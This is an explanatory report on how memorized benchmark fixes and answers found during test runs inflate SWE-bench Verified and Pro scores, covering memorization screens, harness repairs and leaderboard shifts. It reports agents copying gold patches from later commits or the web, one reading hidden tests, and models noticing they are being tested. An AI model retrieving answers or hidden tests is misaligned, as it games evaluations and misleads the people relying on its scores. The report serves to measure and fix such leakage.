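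In the training experiments on code, exposure raised scores on the exposed tasks by roughly 2 to 17 points. If 18% to 65% of Verified's tasks were exposed, as the recall tests suggest, and the gains were the same, the inflation would be between 0.4 and 11 points. The three models that attempted a disguised version of all of Verified scored 6 to 11 points lower than on the original. These falls are towards the top of that range, as one would expect if part of each fall came from losing helpful names. But the training experiments used models far smaller than those at the top of the leaderboards. Larger models can remember more but can also solve more tasks without remembering anything, so their gains could be larger or smaller.

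*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested whether familiarity with a repository helps much more capable models. It identified repositories that Claude models could reproduce almost word for word and compared the models' success on those with their success on others. Opus 5.5 did 4.6 points worse on the memorized repositories and Opus 5 did 8.9 points better, but the margins of error were more than 12 points either way, so a substantial benefit from familiarity is still possible.

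The paper also examined whether Opus 5.5 used what it remembered. In a recall test, the model had reproduced 27 blocks of changed code exactly. When it worked on the corresponding requests, its solutions contained on average only 20% of the lines in those blocks.

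## Scores recalculated without suspect tasks

A developer can also look for signs of memorization in the patches a model submits during an ordinary test. A memorization screen flags every task whose patch looks recalled, and the developer recalculates the score without them. OpenAI and Meta did something similar for GPT-3 and Llama 3, but they flagged questions by searching the training data. A memorization screen examines the patches instead, so anyone who has them can run one.

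### Anthropic's screen for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes such a screen in detail. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic filters benchmark material out of its training data, but it still saw signs of memorization in Verified, in Pro and in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 similar tasks in nine programming languages. It screened all three in the same way:

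1. An auditor based on Claude compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorized the solution. It looks for code copied word for word where other approaches would have worked, and for distinctive comments that match. Its instructions tell it to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.
2. A simple rule flags patches that copy a substantial part of the gold patch's comments. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect how a program runs, so two programmers have little reason to word them identically.
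3. Anthropic runs both checks on every attempt by every model. A single flagged attempt by any model removes the task for all of them.
4. It recalculates each model's score on the tasks that are left, and repeats this for every threshold at which the auditor's probability could count as a flag.

At Anthropic's reference threshold of 0.7, the screen removed 8–15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points, which sets a minimum for the lead that remained:

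| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Minimum lead after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Pro, public split | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |
| Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at the other thresholds, though the results became erratic at the strictest ones, where fewer than about 30 tasks remained. It had also improved on internal benchmarks that Anthropic says are not in any training data. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the model's gains on SWE-bench.

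### Memory of harder tasks

The same analysis contains evidence that Mythos Preview remembered some fixes. As Anthropic loosened the filter and put flagged tasks back, Mythos Preview's score stayed roughly level, while the scores of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell because they did worse on the flagged tasks than on the others. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the more difficult tasks, which the older models could not solve on their own.

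If removing 15% of the tasks cut the lead by 3.5 points, the lead was about 23 points (3.5 / 0.15) larger on those tasks than on the rest. If the screen removed only 8%, the lead was about 44 points larger on the removed tasks.

If the flags were all false alarms, Opus 4.6 would probably have done better on the flagged tasks than on the others, which is the opposite of the observed pattern. A patch that closely matches the gold patch is nearly always correct, so a screen that flagged such patches at random would mostly pick out tasks that are easy for models.

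Overly strict tests are another possible explanation. A patch that passes the test requiring the name `get_annotation`, for example, has to match the gold patch in that detail, even if the model guessed the name. Weaker models would fail these tasks, and a stronger model would pass some of them with patches that look memorized.

A flagged task also doesn't necessarily inflate the score. On one task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution. At the end it seemed to recall the gold patch and submitted that patch's exact helper functions, but it had probably solved the task already.

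### A simulation of the filter

The GitHub user kmdupr33 tried to show, with a simulation in *anthropic-error*, that this kind of analysis cannot rule out memorization. In the simulation, Opus 4.6 has an 80% chance of solving each of 500 invented tasks. Mythos Preview solves every task that Opus solves and about half of those that Opus fails. Each task has a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9, and the simulation adds 0.1 to 0.65 to that score if only Mythos Preview solves the task. Mythos Preview therefore solves about 90% of the tasks on average, and its whole lead comes from tasks whose memorization scores were raised.

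The code then applies a threshold and plots both scores. The lead hardly changes no matter how strict the filter is. If Anthropic's filter worked the same way, Anthropic's stable lead would not be evidence against memorization.

But the code filters each model by its own memorization scores, whereas Anthropic removes a flagged task for every model. Suppose the old model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and the new one solves those 80 plus 10 from memory. Dropping the 10 memorized tasks from only the new model's results leaves it with 80 out of 90, or 89%, while the old model still has 80 out of 100. The new model keeps most of its lead because the filter has removed tasks it would have failed without memorization. Dropping the 10 tasks for both models leaves each with 80 out of 90, and the lead disappears.

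The average results of the simulation can be worked out exactly under either rule:

| Threshold | Lead when each model has its own filter | Lead when both lose the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

Under Anthropic's rule, a lead due entirely to memory would therefore have shrunk by more than half at a threshold of 0.7 and almost vanished at 0.3. Anthropic reports no comparable decline. However, the simulated scores are unrealistic because they are random for every task that Mythos Preview did not gain, including tasks that both models failed. At 0.7, the simulated filter removes about 28% of the tasks, roughly two to three times as many as Anthropic's did.

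Still, even under the correct rule, 4.5 points of a wholly false lead remain at a threshold of 0.7, because about a third of the memorized tasks score below it. The lead would stay the same on average at every threshold if the auditor could not detect memorization at all, or if the model had memorized nothing. Trying many thresholds therefore shows that the result does not depend on the threshold chosen, but it does not show that the auditor can recognize a memorized patch.

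### Exposed tasks that the screen misses

How much a screen achieves depends on two error rates. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of exposed tasks that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of unexposed tasks that it flags by mistake. If *c* is the exposed share of the whole benchmark, the screen leaves behind c(1 − s) exposed tasks and (1 − c)(1 − f) unexposed ones, as shares of the original total. So:

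share still exposed = c(1 − s) / [c(1 − s) + (1 − c)(1 − f)]

In the earlier worked example, a model had seen 150 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, so *c* is 0.30. Suppose that a screen catches half of the exposed tasks and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It removes 75 exposed tasks and about 18 unexposed ones, leaving about 407 tasks, of which 75 are still exposed. Removing nearly a fifth of the benchmark has reduced the exposed share only from 30% to 18%.

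The next table shows results for different sensitivities, with the other assumptions unchanged. The last column is the inflation left in the recalculated score, which is the remaining exposed share multiplied by the example's gain of 0.45 per exposed task.

| Sensitivity | Tasks removed | Remaining tasks still exposed | Remaining inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% | 26.5% | 11.9 points |
| 50% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 8.3 points |
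| 80% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 3.7 points |
| 95% | 32.0% | 2.2% | 1.0 point |

Anthropic did not estimate its auditor's error rates, and readers cannot work them out from the number of flagged tasks. If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of unexposed tasks, removing 8–15% of a benchmark could mean that 30% of the tasks were exposed and the auditor caught between 15% and 38% of them, leaving more than a fifth of the remaining tasks exposed. It could equally mean that 4–12% of the tasks were exposed and the auditor caught 90% of them, leaving less than 2% of the remaining tasks exposed. Anthropic could narrow this down by running the auditor on tasks created after a model's training, where every flag is a false alarm, and on models deliberately trained on known fixes.

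Sensitivity is probably low, because a model can benefit from exposure without copying anything that an auditor would notice. GPT-5.2, for example, needed to recall only the name `edit_only` and could have written all the code around it itself. When Opus 5.5 worked on code that it could recite, few of the recited lines appeared in its solutions. It may not have used what it remembered, in which case those tasks did not inflate its score, but if it did, comparing its solutions with the gold patch would have missed most of the evidence.

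Endor Labs, a software security company, judged that Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 38 of 200 tasks (19%) in the company's benchmark of security fixes, almost always by recalling the original fix. That is somewhat more than Anthropic's 8–15%, but the tasks and detection methods differed.

### When there are few ways to write a fix

A close match with the gold patch is good evidence of memorization only if a programmer who had never seen the patch would probably have written something else. Nearly everyone who understands the Django username bug would make the same tiny change, so an auditor that flags matches will flag honest solutions too. Discounting matches on obvious fixes avoids this but lets memorized solutions through.

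Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are exposed. For a tiny fix, a model's patch might match the gold patch 95% of the time if the model has seen the fix and 80% of the time if it hasn't, so a match raises the probability of exposure from 30% to only 34%. For a hundred-line patch, the chances of a close match might be 30% with exposure and 1% without, so a match raises the probability to 93%. The absence of a match lowers it only to 23%, because even a model that has seen a long patch will usually write its own version.

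A screen should therefore make different mistakes on the two benchmarks. Many Verified fixes are short, so a match with the gold patch is ambiguous evidence of memorization. A match is stronger evidence on Pro, where gold patches are much longer, but a model can also more easily use part of what it remembers without producing a match.

### A lead compared with a score

Anthropic's screen mainly tested whether Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, and the evidence that it is better is fairly strong, particularly on Pro. If 15% of Pro was flagged, Mythos Preview would still lead by 9.4 points even if it would have failed every flagged task without memorization and none of Opus 4.6's passes relied on memorization. On Verified, where the lead is 13.1 points, the same pessimistic assumptions about memorization could eliminate it. For differences in exposure to explain the whole 24.4-point lead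 on Pro, with a gain of 0.45 per exposed task, Mythos Preview would need to have seen 54 percentage points more of the benchmark than Opus 4.6.

Neither calculation gives the score that Mythos Preview would have got without exposure. If contamination raised both models' scores by 10 points, both would be 10 points too high even though the gap between them would be correct. Shared exposure is quite likely, since one company trained both models and probably reused much of the data. The recalculated scores also cover only Claude models, so they do not show how Mythos Preview compares with OpenAI's or Google's models on equally clean tasks.

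Anthropic used a more direct method for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. After finding most of the questions and answers in its training data, it altered 100 questions or charts so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For instance, a question might ask for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, so memorized answers probably contributed little. This method checks for inflation in each model's own score, which a stable lead cannot show, but with only 100 questions it could miss an effect of several points.

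MMMU-Pro uses images from sources such as textbooks and exams. Anthropic found many of these images in its training data and could not easily write equivalent questions, so it left the score out of the system card. It also found signs of memorization on Verified and Pro, but continued to publish full scores for both because it judged that the screen had dealt with the concern.

### Notes in launch announcements

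Later in April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 64.3% on Pro. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic said that its screens had flagged some tasks in Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that without them the model's "margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds". The footnote does not give the number of flagged tasks, the threshold or the recalculated scores.

A week or so later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed Opus 4.7's 64.3% on Pro beside 58.6% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI marked the benchmark with an asterisk and wrote below the table that AI labs had noticed evidence of memorization on it. The note doesn't identify the models or state whether GPT-5.5 was one of them. Pro was the only coding benchmark in the table on which GPT-5.5 trailed Opus 4.7, so OpenAI had an interest in casting doubt on it. But OpenAI had recommended Pro only two months earlier, partly because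 it had found little sign of recall there.

The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* argued that the two scores cannot be compared directly, because Anthropic published neither the flagged tasks nor the score without them, and OpenAI did not disclose whether its own model showed the same signs. This criticism is fair, but the post goes too far when it declares that Opus 4.7's lead is not real. With a gain of 0.45 per exposed task, contamination would account for the whole 5.7-point gap if the share of tasks Opus 4.7 had seen was about 13 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's. That is plausible, given how many tasks Anthropic's screen removed for Mythos Preview, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

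Such a short footnote is also easy to misread. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic left out the flagged tasks when it reported Opus 4.7's headline scores. In the footnote, Anthropic claims only that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without those tasks, and the headline scores for Mythos Preview included every task.

### Scale AI's similarity check

SWE Atlas is a later benchmark from Scale AI, which also made Pro. In its 284 tasks, a model answers questions about a repository, writes tests, or refactors code (reorganizes it without changing what it does). The refactoring tasks come from merged pull requests, so Raghavendra and colleagues checked whether models were reproducing the original changes.

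They compared the lines added by each passing patch with those in the gold patch. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of lines that appear in both patches by the number of different lines that appear in either. It is 0 if the patches have no lines in common and 1 if they add the same lines. On refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test writing, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

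If the patches are of equal length, the refactoring results mean that about two-thirds of Opus 4.6's added lines and half of GPT-5.4's also appeared in the gold patch. Raghavendra and colleagues interpret the results as meaning that models share a third to a half of their added lines with the gold patch and write the rest independently. But the similarity measure counts the unshared lines of both patches, so it understates the overlap. For example, two patches that each add 100 lines and share 68 have 132 different lines in total, so their similarity is 68 / 132, or about 0.51.

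This may have an innocent explanation. Refactoring often moves existing code, and 64% of the tasks specify the interface that the new code must have, so independent solutions should share many lines. Models have much more freedom when they write tests, which would explain the lower figures there. The check has no comparison group that would show how much overlap is normal, such as refactoring tasks too new for the models to have seen.

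Averages can also hide a group of memorized tasks. If a model copied the gold patch exactly on 30% of the tasks and had a similarity of 0.3 on the rest, its average would be 0.51. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that memorization should produce a cluster of patches with a similarity near 1, and say the distribution they observed is inconsistent with word-for-word copying. But their tables contain only the averages, and they acknowledge that the check does not prove the tasks were uncontaminated.

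### Later system cards

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro. It gives no new results from memorization screening and refers readers to the analysis of Mythos Preview. That analysis examined only patches from earlier models, so it cannot show how many tasks Mythos 5 had memorized.

Anthropic also changed its description of Pro. In its April system card, it described the benchmark as having "no public ground-truth leakage", meaning that the answers were not public, even though it reported signs of memorization in the same card. In June, it changed "no" to "reduced".

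The contents page of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists Pro but no longer Verified, and it shows no section on contamination. Both models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, nine months after Scale released Pro, so their training data could include even Scale's rewritten task descriptions.

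## Answers found while the test is running

Run-time leakage can raise a model's score even when the model has memorized nothing. The agent may find the accepted fix in the repository's later commits if the harness hasn't removed them. It may also find the fix on the web, where GitHub shows the merged pull request and the corrected files.

An agent can find the fix without trying to cheat. Programmers often check a file's history to learn why someone wrote a line the way they did, or search the web for an error message. Neither search can turn up the fix for a new bug, because nobody has written it yet, but the fix for a benchmark task may be the first result.

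Looking up answers during the test raises a score much as contamination does, but the effect is easier to measure because an evaluator can remove the answers from the environment and rerun the same model.

### Cursor's strict harness

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, studied this problem on Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor first read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on Pro at its highest effort setting, Max. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix.

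In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's history for the later commit. A few cases across both benchmarks were more direct. One agent found a web page with a task's gold patch and hidden tests. Another obtained the hidden tests and copied the exact error message they required, so it could have passed even if the task description never mentioned that message.

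Cursor then closed both routes. Its strict harness replaces the repository's history with a single commit before the agent starts, and restores the original only for grading. It also blocks the internet, except for package registries, the sites from which programmers install software libraries. On Pro, the scores changed as follows:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
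| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 point |

Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a much smaller drop than the 63% might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55% of all tasks at the higher score. If the model had failed every one of those without the answer, its score would have dropped to about 32%, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of them on its own. The share of runs that retrieve an answer is therefore a poor measure of how much the score is inflated.

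Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with the companies whose models it tested, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the study found that Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest fall in score on Pro, and Jain says Cursor no longer treats Composer's standard score on Pro as reliable.

How far scores fall also depends on the set-up. Cursor used older environment images (saved copies of the software in which agents work), from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later commits from theirs. Agents also tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Jain does not report checking the auditor's verdicts against those of human reviewers, but the score comparison doesn't rely on the auditor's verdicts.

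Blocking the internet and deleting the history can also remove legitimate help, such as documentation, discussions of similar errors and earlier commits that explain the code. This may explain some of the 14.1 points lost. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing under the same restrictions, which suggests that the tasks don't usually require such help, though a newer model may make better use of it. Some answers may also get past the restrictions, because a package registry can contain a later release of the project with the bug fixed.

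### Removing only the later history

*Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower experiment from AWS, Amazon's cloud company. The researchers found that Pro's official environments include commits made after the task's starting point. They made a sanitized version that removes these commits but keeps the same files and earlier history. Internet access was off throughout, so the only difference was whether the agent could see the later commits.

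They compared 13 models on all 731 public tasks using one simple harness. They also counted direct leaks, meaning tasks that a model passed after opening the exact commit that contained the gold patch. The next table gives the six models whose scores changed most or whose rank matters here, along with Qwen3-Coder Next, an open model from Alibaba that they tested separately:

| Model | Developer's published score | Official environment | Sanitized environment | Fall in Pass@1 | Direct leaks |
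|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 points | 4.67% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 points | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 points | 5.33% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56.8% | 58.57% | 57.45% | 1.12 points | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 52.0% | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 points | 0.65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 points | 0.21% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 44.3% | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 points | – |

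The other seven models' scores changed by about 0.6 points or less. Each score has a margin of error of about ±1.6 points, so differences of about a point could easily be chance. The drops for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Coder Next are too large to be easily explained by chance.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the count of direct leaks misses a lot. An agent can learn the fix from a later commit that contains the same lines, or learn where to look from a commit message. This may be why Opus 4.6 lost more points than its direct leaks would account for. GPT-5.4 lost fewer than its direct leaks would account for, perhaps because it would have solved some of those tasks anyway.

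This experiment gives a cleaner estimate than Cursor's because the agents kept the earlier history and had no internet access in either version. But it measures only the effect of answers found in the history, and in Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 used the web about six times as often.

The two studies got different results for Opus 4.6. Its score barely changed under Cursor's restrictions, which closed both routes, but fell nearly seven points in the AWS harness when only the later history was removed. The studies used the same model with different prompts and tools. Evaluators therefore can't treat a model's tendency to look up answers as a fixed property that they only need to measure once.

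### Datacurve's findings

Datacurve, whose review of Pro's grading also found many wrong verdicts, saw the same behaviour in its sample of 30 Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve judged that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each passed by reading the answer in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. If the two models passed about as often in this sample as in Anthropic's published results, those runs made up roughly a fifth of their passes.

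This agrees better with the AWS result for Opus 4.6 than with Cursor's, but the sample is small. With three attempts at each of 30 tasks, 12% is about 11 runs, which could come from as few as four tasks. VentureBeat's conclusion that Claude uses the history while most models ignore it is also too broad. In the AWS study, GPT-5.4 had more direct leaks than any Claude model, and four of the six Claude models hardly used the history.

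Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, originally had a similar weakness. Its environments could show later commits, which would have given away the answer if the project had since added the requested feature. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the company searched the projects as they stood on 5 June and found no such cases, but deleted the later history anyway.

Across ten combinations of model and effort setting, the new version changed scores by between −3.8 and +9.1 points. Opus 4.8 at its highest setting gained 0.8 points. But Datacurve also changed how it grades patches and removed unreliable tests, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the history.

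### Why some models gain more than others

Many of the differences arise because some models routinely read the history when they explore a project, while others go straight to the files. Gupta and colleagues showed that a prompt can easily change this habit. They told four Qwen models to check a file's history before editing it and to search all branches for names mentioned in the task.

| Model | Sanitized environment | Official environment | Official environment with history instructions |
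|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 43.39% | 57.75% | 64.51% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 49.68% | 51.40% | 66.81% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.68% | 47.44% | 55.51% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 45.22% | 46.70% | 48.91% |

Qwen3.6 27B gained 15 points from the instructions and outscored all 13 models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Some of this gain could be legitimate, since earlier commits can also help a programmer. To find out how much, Gupta and colleagues would have had to give the same instructions in the sanitized environment.

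Endor Labs found that forbidding agents to inspect the history largely stopped them from cheating that way on its security benchmark, though Claude Fable 5 still did so once. An instruction can't stop a model from using what it remembers, as Fable 5 mostly did.

Another cause is that some agents realize they are taking a test. In one Multilingual task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program that processes data. The installed version already contained the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Snorkel AI (2026) reports similar behaviour on its Senior SWE-Bench. On one task, Opus 4.8 wrote "This is a benchmark task with an intentionally introduced bug" and decided to compare the code with an earlier version.

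Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often. This fits the Claude models in Cursor's study, but the GPT models did not show the same increase. Qwen3-Coder Next is also a counterexample, since it gained more from the history than much stronger models did. As with contamination, a weaker model may gain more from each answer.

On Multilingual, the strict harness lowered Opus 4.8's score by 4 to 5 points at its three lowest effort settings and by 8 to 9 at its two highest. At higher effort, an agent runs longer and has more chances to come across the fix.

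### Changes in rank

Because models gain so unevenly from looking up answers, a leaderboard partly ranks them by how often they find the fix. Cursor's results for Multilingual include 18 combinations of model and effort setting, of which these five show the largest effects on the order or the smallest:

| Model and setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Place, standard | Place, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
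| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 1st | 1st |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 3rd | 3rd |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 9th | 18th |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 11th | 13th |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 15th | 8th |

Composer 2.5 drops from the middle to last place, while Opus 4.6 rises seven places even though its score barely changes. Opus 4.8 stays first, but its lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from nearly 15 points to 6. The middle rankings are less certain because many scores are within a point of each other and Multilingual has only 300 tasks.

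In the AWS study, Opus 4.6 ranks third of the 13 models on Pro in the official environment, but falls to eighth after the later history is removed. It goes from leading Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 by about three points to trailing it by about three.

Retrieved answers can also look like memorized ones. A patch copied from a later commit matches the gold patch as closely as one recalled from training, so a memorization screen that compares only the patches would flag both. Removing the later commits would prevent only the copying.

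### Repairs to the environments

Members of the SWE-bench team wrote on Hacker News that the leak in their environments was an ordinary bug, and that their code for hiding later commits didn't work as well as they had thought. Jain notes that they have since removed the later history from their environment images, with further cleanup in early 2026. The repair covers the team's own benchmarks but not SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI maintains.

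When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes all repository history from after the date of the original issue. Its scores are less likely to be inflated by run-time leakage than those from a harness that leaves either route open, though the model may still remember solutions from its training data.

CAIS (the Center for AI Safety) found both routes open in Pro and published a repaired copy of the public tasks. The copy starts each repository with a single new commit and blocks GitHub's main addresses. Other sites with copies of the code remain reachable, and the original history stays in a hidden folder until grading. CAIS warned that stronger models might get around its fixes, and that the official copy in Harbor, a widely used system for running benchmarks, might still be unrepaired.

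The software company Superconductor deletes only the history after the starting point, so agents can still consult older commits as a programmer would. This avoids one of the drawbacks of Cursor's and CAIS's approach.

Gupta and colleagues, whose paper cites results from September 2026, still describe Pro's official environments as leaking. A repair by another organization doesn't change scores that developers have already published. Morph, which sells coding tools, reports that Scale's three best public results come from the mini-swe-agent harness. The harness's maintainers closed a history leak in March 2026, so any of these results that Scale obtained earlier could be too high.

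Subtracting Cursor's 14 points from every published result would be wrong, even for scores that predate a repair. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's score for Opus 4.8 on Pro as 69.2%, which is below both the 87.1% in Cursor's standard harness and the 73.0% in its strict one. Gupta and colleagues got 68.5% with the internet off and the later history still available. Anthropic's score therefore probably doesn't include web lookups on the scale that Cursor saw.

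Anthropic reports 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, and the model scored 79.1% in the AWS harness. Web access isn't needed to explain a score that high, but the AWS run left the later history available, and Gupta and colleagues give no sanitized result for the model. The developer of Qwen3-Coder Next reports 44.3%, which is close to the model's sanitized score and more than 13 points below its score in the official environment, so the developer had probably already closed the leak.

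None of the four flaw categories in OpenAI's audit of Pro covers answers an agent can find while it works, so repairing every task OpenAI judged broken would not solve this problem.

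## Why scores differ between Verified, Pro and newer tasks

Models score much lower on Pro than on Verified, partly because Pro's tasks are harder. Even a model that had never seen either benchmark would score lower on Pro. The coding-tool company Morph calls the difference in scores "the cleanest measure of how much Verified overstates capability", but that difference also reflects the harder tasks.

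The table below gives the gap for several models. Morph collected most of the developers' own scores. The Verified score for Opus 4.6 comes from *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) and is from a run by the SWE-bench team in its simple harness, mini-swe-agent. Scale used SWE-Agent, an older harness from the same team, for Pro's first results.

| Model | Date | Harness | Verified | Pro, public split | Gap |
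|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | Developers' (Verified), SWE-Agent (Pro) | over 70% | 23.3% | over 46 points |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anthropic's (Verified), SWE-Agent (Pro) | 80.9% | 45.9% | 35.0 points |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Anthropic's | 80.9% | 52.0% | 28.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Google's | 80.6% | 54.2% | 26.4 points |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | mini-swe-agent | 75.6% | 51.9% | 23.7 points |
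| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic's | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 points |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic's | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 points |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Anthropic's | – | 89.9% | – |

The gap combines two differences:

gap = difference in scores without exposure + (inflation on Verified − inflation on Pro)

A model's scores on Verified and Pro alone don't show how much of the gap between them comes from contamination. The training experiments and recall tests together suggested that contamination inflates Verified scores by 0.4 to 11 points. Even if it added 11 points to Opus 4.5's Verified score and nothing to its Pro score, about 18 points of the model's 28.9-point gap would have another cause.

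The gap between Verified and Pro scores is shrinking, but this could happen without any fall in contamination. A model that scores 95% on Verified has almost no room to improve there, so further progress shows up mainly on Pro. Exposure to Pro's tasks would also narrow the gap.

### Harder tasks and longer descriptions

Deng and colleagues report that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. They left such small fixes out of Pro, where every gold patch changes at least 10 lines, and 107 on average. In their tests, models did much worse on tasks that required changes to more files.

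Difficulty also matters within Verified. Liu and colleagues compared the tasks that all of the top ten submissions solved with the tasks that none of them solved. They found that OpenAI's reviewers had expected 49% of the solved tasks to take under fifteen minutes, compared with 14% of the unsolved ones.

Scores also depend heavily on which projects the tasks come from. Verified is entirely in Python, and Django alone provides 231 of its tasks. On some of Pro's repositories, every model that Deng and colleagues tested solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. The models generally did better on Python and Go than on JavaScript and TypeScript. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), however, Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% of 60 Python tasks but only 15.0% of 60 Go tasks, so the projects probably matter as much as the language.

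Pro's tasks are easier because Scale's writers added requirements and interfaces to the problem statements. In a revised version of their paper, Deng and colleagues tested models with the problem statements alone. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The code and tests were the same, but without the added text a model often couldn't know which names or behaviour the tests required.

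A longer solution doesn't always mean a lower score. Machine Herald (2026) reports that reference solutions in Datacurve's DeepSWE average 668 lines across seven files, and that its prompts are less than half as long as Pro's. Yet GPT-5.5 solved 70% of DeepSWE and, according to OpenAI, 58.6% of Pro. The harnesses differed, but Pro's unfair tests probably account for some of the gap.

### How much the harness changes a score

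Scale and the AI developers have tested many of the same models on Pro's public split, and the next table lists their scores. Scale's scores come from its leaderboard, where Deng and colleagues name the harness. The developer's score for GPT-5.2 comes from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro (public)*.

| Model | Scale's harness | Scale's score | Developer's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
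| GPT-5.4 | mini-swe-agent | 59.1% | 57.7% | −1.4 points |
| Opus 4.6 | mini-swe-agent | 51.9% | 53.4% | +1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | mini-swe-agent | 46.1% | 54.2% | +8.1 points |
| Opus 4.5 | SWE-Agent | 45.9% | 52.0% | +6.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | SWE-Agent | 41.0% | 56.4% | +15.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | SWE-Agent | 29.9% | 56% | +26 points |

Morph puts the developers' advantage at 10 to 30 points, but in this table only the two GPT-5.2 models show a gap that large. For GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, Scale's results agree with the developers' within the margin of error. The older harness isn't necessarily worse for every model, since Deng and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well in both.

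Limits on how long a model may work can affect scores even more than the choice of harness. In one set of SWE-Agent runs, Deng and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 turns or $2 of spending. In another, Scale allowed 250 turns with no cost limit. Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% under the tighter limits to 42.7% under the looser ones, and GPT-5's at high effort rose from 25.9% to 41.8%. GPT-5 therefore went from leading Sonnet 4 by 8.3 points to trailing it by 0.9.

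In the limited runs, 73% of GPT-5's failures and 56% of Sonnet 4's ended without a submitted patch. Many of Sonnet 4's failures occurred because it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, or kept reading files without making progress. These failures are weak evidence about whether the model could have written the fix. Scores varied even under the looser settings. Deng and colleagues had earlier published 36.3% for GPT-5 from an initial run with 250 turns and no cost limit.

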